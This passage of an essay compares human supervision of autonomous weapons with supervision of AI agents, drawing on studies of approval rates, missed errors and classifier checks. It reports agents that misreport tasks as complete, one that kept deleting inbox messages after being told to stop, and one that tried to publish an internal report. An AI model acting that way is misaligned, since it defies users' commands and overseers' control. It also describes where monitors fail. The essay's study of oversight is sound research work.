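Wood's view depends on what control means. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a system is under control only if it responds to the moral reasons of the people behind it and its actions can be traced to someone with a proper moral understanding. They think autonomous weapons fail the first condition. Wood replies that a thermostat is under his control even though it cannot respond to his reason for turning up the heating, such as a colleague whom the cold could make ill. If he forgets to turn it up, he has failed to use his control properly. By the same reasoning, a badly chosen attack would be negligent, but the weapon would still be under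 control.

The comparison works less well when circumstances change after launch. A commander may have had good reason to think an area was empty and still be unable to respond when a farmer drives into it. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every 50 hours, the chance that at least one enters during a mission of t hours is

1 − e^(−t/50)

That is 2 per cent for one hour, 18 per cent for ten and 38 per cent for a full day. Short missions are therefore very important to Wood's argument. He accepts that more extensive precautions are needed as the time and distance between launch and impact increase.

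People can also make mistakes when they set the limits, as they did with Patriot. Its missile criteria were too broad, and one battery had not loaded its IFF codes. Both were failures of the kind of control that Wood relies on.

His argument applies only if the people who use the weapon understand it well enough to foresee its effects and the weapon does not learn new behaviour in the field. He also assumes that states act in good faith, and he says he is not arguing in favour of such weapons. His argument therefore shows that an unsupervised weapon can be under human control, but it does not show that a particular weapon is safe enough to use.

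### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, draws a different lesson about human error than Sharkey, who uses her Tomahawk research to argue against relying on human approval. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues for replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions it remains so. They would separately certify that the weapon could identify and engage such targets better than people could.

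Cummings uses two accidents to show how the task changes with the target. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors. The pilots had to identify an unexpected, moving target under time pressure, and she thinks people in that position will often misidentify the target.

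The second accident was the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but planners had supplied the wrong coordinates. For fixed, well-mapped targets like the warehouse, Cummings thinks people exercise the most meaningful control when they approve the target, often days before the attack. She argues that a missile such as the Tomahawk can then hit the target more reliably than a pilot can.

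Certification would put the burden of proof on the companies that make a weapon and the forces that buy it, so a bored supervisor would no longer have to make up for a weapon that should have failed its tests. Cummings also wants to end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

But she concedes that nobody knows how to certify the weapons that worry people most. In 2019, machine-learning image recognition did not meet her standard, and engineers could not predict when it would misidentify something. Image recognition has improved since then, but weapons that use it still need a test that covers the conditions they will meet in war.

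Even a simple comparison of human and weapon error rates would take many trials. Suppose people wrongly attack 5 per cent of the protected objects in a test and the weapon wrongly attacks 2 per cent. Testers would need to show about 590 such objects to each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The result might hold only for the places and conditions tested. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven, a Pentagon system that analyses images. Its developers first trained it on images from Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until they added images from there.

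The group would require developers to record a system's known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. This record would help only if commanders acted on it, and the Army failed to act on Patriot's known misclassifications before 2003.

### Comparing machines with real people

Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, supports Cummings's proposal and makes a broader case against human control. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He cites estimates that misidentification caused about half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq together.

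Heller largely accepts premise 3. In his view, a supervisor can either watch constantly, which is impractical, or wait until the weapon selects a target and then switch suddenly to a demanding task, when mistakes are very likely. He expects faster weapons and swarm attacks to make supervision even harder. But he concludes that people should make their decisions before the battle, when they have time to think, and then let the weapon act without them.

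The same evidence about supervisors can therefore support either a ban or the removal of the supervisor, depending on how well the weapon performs alone. Heller writes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than human soldiers do. This compares future weapons with current soldiers, which is not much fairer than judging current weapons against ideal soldiers.

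Having more time doesn't guarantee better decisions. The planners of the embassy bombing were not in combat, yet a review process failed to catch their mistake. Heller accepts that biases would still affect people who program and activate weapons, though less often.

The useful comparison is between the weapon with a supervisor and the same weapon without one. Suppose the weapon is wrong once in 100 engagements, and the supervisor stops half of wrong shots and 1 per cent of correct ones. In 10,000 engagements, the supervisor stops 50 wrong shots and 99 correct ones. The supervisor then prevents more harm than they cause only if a wrong shot does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a correct one. If the weapon is wrong once in 1,000 engagements, a wrong shot has to do about 20 times as much harm. Heller's case is therefore strongest for a very accurate weapon that defends people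 from missiles, and much weaker for an attack that could wait.

### Keeping automatic missile defence

Hawley, the Army psychologist who investigated the Patriot shootdowns, would keep highly automated missile defence but use it more carefully, letting it run almost by itself during a missile raid and relying on expert crews to question it at other times. His approach takes into account the people an incoming missile would kill if the crew waited to fire, whom a simple argument for prohibition can overlook.

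But a raid and friendly traffic can occur together, as they did in 2003. Someone also has to decide when to switch the weapon to automatic, and everyone who gives orders for its use has to know which mode it is in.

Careful use is also hard to enforce. According to Hawley, the Army had still not given crews the training he thought they needed by 2017. If safe automatic operation depends on expert crews, a force without them should not use that argument to justify automatic operation. A regulation could allow automatic mode only for units whose crews had recently passed a simulator test that included false labels, but it would have to let commanders make an exception when missiles were incoming.

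### Who takes the blame

Keeping a supervisor who cannot do the job may be worse than having none, because others may hold the supervisor responsible. In the nine-second example, even an alert supervisor fails to stop about six wrong shots in seven. After an accident, investigators could note that the supervisor was on duty, had a stop key and didn't use it. The company that designed the display and the commander who chose automatic mode might then escape scrutiny.

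After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding a tactical director. Blaming someone for missing a chance that lasted a few seconds, and that most trained people would also have missed, does little to prevent the next accident.

Supervisors could also be blamed for using the veto, as they would be under the Lieber Institute commentary's proposed penalties for unjustified overrides. The commentary also argues that commanders cannot be held responsible for a weapon they cannot even turn off. The same reasoning should protect a supervisor who has a working stop key but realistically no time to use it.

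A fairer rule would compare the supervisor with other trained people. If most crews fail to stop the same shot in a simulator with the same display and the same number of seconds, investigators should look first at the people who designed, bought and deployed the weapon. Control before launch makes responsibility clearer, because the commander had time to think when choosing the area, the timing and the permitted targets. But so many people plan an attack, write the software and approve the tests that it could still be impossible to hold any one of them responsible.

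### Findings that would favour one position over another

These positions rest on different factual claims, and tests could support some of them over others.

| If tests or records showed that... | A fair reader should move towards... |
|---|---|
| Trained crews stop most plausible wrong engagements, even late in a quiet watch | Keeping the veto |
| Fresh crews stop most of them but crews late in a watch do not | Limits on watch length, not a ban |
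| Fresh crews also accept most false labels | Better displays and training, or limits that do not rely on a supervisor |
| Crews approve nearly as many wrong shots as they fail to veto | Setting limits before launch, since approval adds little |
| Civilians or friendly aircraft often enter areas that planners thought were clear | Shorter missions, with a person able to call off the attack |
| The weapon alone makes fewer serious errors than it does with a supervisor, in varied and realistic tests | Cummings's and Heller's position |
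| The weapon's error rate rises sharply in unfamiliar conditions | Prohibition, or very narrow permitted uses |

No one has published most of these results for a real weapon and its crew. Until someone does, the choice between a ban and regulation depends heavily on who has to prove their case. Sharkey sees less room for conjecture about future technology when it is violent, and Cummings, who opposes a ban, still wants manufacturers and armed forces to prove that a weapon is safe before they use it. That demand is reasonable for a weapon that attacks, since armed forces can usually use a different weapon or wait. But withdrawing a missile defence that already protects a city or a ship until the tests are complete could also lead to deaths, so the case for keeping it in service under tight limits during testing is stronger.

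## Supervising autonomous AI agents

Public evidence on how often weapon crews catch errors is scarce, but companies and researchers have begun to measure how often people who supervise AI agents catch them. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Coding agents read a program's files, edit them and run commands. Office agents search the web, send messages and make bookings.

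A person starts an AI agent with a written request, then watches it or does other work until a notification arrives, and can interrupt it at any time. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can change how many of its actions need their approval, much as a Patriot crew can switch modes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, which kept the user in the loop. Users could also turn these requests off, which left them on the loop.

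In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The agent then usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The new default therefore moved many users from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately rather than treat it as an inevitable result of greater capability.

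### How the task compares with supervising a weapon

| | Air-defence weapon | Coding or office agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often errors occur | Wrong engagements may be months or years apart | Faulty work is common, but destructive actions seem rare |
| Time to stop an error | Often between 9 seconds and a few minutes | Seconds once a command runs, but no limit while the agent waits for approval |
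| Systems per supervisor | Usually one weapon, with several possible engagements | Often several agents, alongside the person's own work |
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | No | Often for edited files, but not for leaked data |
| Whether work can pause | Rarely during an attack | Usually, at the cost of a delay |

People who supervise agents get much more practice at finding errors. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 41 per cent of the 203 developers it surveyed often saw agents report that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. But Anthropic thinks most approval requests are for safe, routine commands, so someone who often corrects an agent's code may still have no experience of stopping it from deleting a database.

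A person can take hours to answer an approval request but may have very little time to stop an agent that is already running. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox. She noticed the error and told the agent to stop, but it did not. In 2026, large numbers of agents also took unauthorised actions faster than people could follow.

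Some users don't watch their agents at all. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and reviewed the results in the morning. It also describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who had started 2,425 sessions since December, too many for anyone to read every step.

People who supervise AI agents have two main advantages, which are that they can undo actions and they can wait. If an agent damages a file, a developer can often restore an earlier version. But publishing an internal document can't be undone once people have read it. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, after failing to upload an internal report, tried to publish it on a public website. A classifier blocked the attempt.

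Unlike a weapon supervisor on a quiet night, who has too little to do, a person supervising three AI agents under a deadline has too much. The complacency experiments, in which people checked automation less when other tasks competed for their attention, may therefore be a better guide to agent supervision than Mackworth's clock test.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic studied its users' behaviour in February 2026. According to The Decoder, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent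 run and step in when something goes wrong. The longest uninterrupted runs exceeded 40 minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

This looks like a gradual move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control, but experience may not be the only cause. People who dislike approving every step may be more likely to keep using the agent for 750 sessions. Others may take time to discover the setting.

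By August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. They rejected the agent's plans much more often, 39 per cent of the time. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. A reviewer who rejected 3 per cent might be stopping mostly harmless commands and missing the dangerous ones. Researchers can't tell from approval and interruption rates how many errors people miss unless they also know which actions were wrong.

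In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the finished code were not significantly more careful about approving the agent's actions. Of these developers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so a good code review may not reveal the harm.

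Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they cannot establish that awareness makes people careless, but they give little reason to think that warnings alone will make people check.

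For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so designers should not treat them as a lasting preference. If software learned from a tired user's approvals, it would request approval less often because the user had stopped reading the requests.

### How many mistakes people catch

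Anthropic's August report also includes an experiment that measured missed errors. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

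The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Of the experiments on agents described here, only this one reports a decline over a session like the vigilance decrement. But Anthropic does not state whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also does not report how often testers rejected safe commands at each stage, so it is unclear whether they became more reluctant to reject anything or stopped reading.

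Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its own product. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, so developers working on their employer's live database might be more careful. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that automatic checks are better than constant requests, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

A second check by a person would barely have reduced those misses. Testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The testers' misses were correlated with the classifier's, as is often the case when two observers share a task.

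People did far better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these unrequested actions and allowed 94 per cent of the actions the task required. Nearly all of them allowed one unrequested action, a phone call to the airport, which was technically outside the task but hardly alarming. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 per cent.

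The rarity of unwanted actions could explain much of the gap between these experiments. Catching 59.6 per cent of unwanted actions while blocking about 6 per cent of required ones gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. An ideal observer with that sensitivity, who considered misses and false alarms equally bad, would catch about 74 per cent of unwanted actions if they made up 7 in every 18 actions, but only about 5 per cent if they made up one in 100, even without being tired or distracted. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of familiar actions, whereas Anthropic's testers had to judge technical commands.

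Errors that leave no visible sign are harder to catch than visible failures. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because their general checks could not expose the particular fault. Like the Patriot crews, they were looking but lacked the evidence to recognise the error.

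A better display may not supply that evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer despite human supervision. They later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

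### How agents may weaken their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually damages the abilities it requires. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. As people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill to judge it, a problem Bainbridge warned about in earlier automation. If developers then train new agents on careless approvals, those agents could learn that the approved behaviour is acceptable.

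The evidence for these steps is uneven. Decades of research support the claim that people lose skill and awareness when they work with older forms of automation. For AI agents, much of the evidence is self-reported. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, said their own coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that evidence does not show whether those people would miss an agent's mistake.

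Agents can reduce a person's work and still be tiring to supervise. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so long-term effects could matter, but Yan's sessions lasted only about 11 minutes. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow people for months and compare them with others who kept doing the work by hand.

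### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for instance in hiring or critical infrastructure, so many ordinary coding agents probably fall outside this category. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the required oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

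Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. These duties cover all four steps of a veto, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for paying little attention to whether people can realistically do all this for every decision.

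A company could therefore warn its staff about automation bias and give them a working stop button, yet the staff might catch only one dangerous action in 20. Gaube and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A company would need test results to show that its oversight does this.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore places no duty on a Patriot crew or on the maker of a purely military drone.

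### Which remedies also suit weapons

**Approval for irreversible acts.** An agent that asks only before it does something irreversible makes fewer requests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes basing an agent's autonomy on an action's consequences, reversibility and urgency, whether someone can verify the result, and whether an adversary might interfere. An agent might then edit a draft alone but ask before making a payment. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) similarly reserves high-risk decisions for people. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

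The same rule would not reduce the number of requests from a weapon, because every shot is irreversible. The rule also suits only attacks that can wait.

People who receive fewer requests do not necessarily answer them more carefully. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. Yan does not establish why, but people may have relaxed because they felt their rules had already dealt with the danger.

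Firm limits set beforehand avoid this problem, and they carry over to weapons better than any other remedy here. The "never" rules in Yan's experiment blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. An employer can keep an agent away from payments and customer records, just as a commander can restrict a munition to a small area for an hour. In both cases, someone has to choose the limits well. Anthropic describes isolating an agent from the rest of a computer as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new ability separately.

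**Automatic alerts.** People in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment easily recognised visible failures, so software that makes hidden failures visible should help. On a weapon, an alert could show that a supposed missile is flying at the speed of a jet. But the alert needs to use separate evidence, because a second program that reads the same false radar track could repeat the first one's mistake. Ghanem also warns that AI models with similar training may fail on the same cases. Letting the software block actions by itself is also much riskier for missile defence.

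A supervisor can closely review a random sample of an agent's actions instead of glancing at all of them. If one action in 100 is harmful, a supervisor who carefully reviews 300 random actions has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful action. The amount of review needed varies even between similar agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own, but to reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent. An air-defence force could discover that its software mislabels friendly jets by sampling recorded tracks, but sampling after a shot is too late to save the aircraft.

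Employers could occasionally plant a harmless fake request, as Anthropic did in its experiment and as airports do with pictures of weapons. If 100 developers each saw one a week, the employer would have about 400 results in a month, and dangerous requests would seem less rare. The developers could also learn immediately whether they caught the fake. Weapon crews can safely practise this way only in a simulator.
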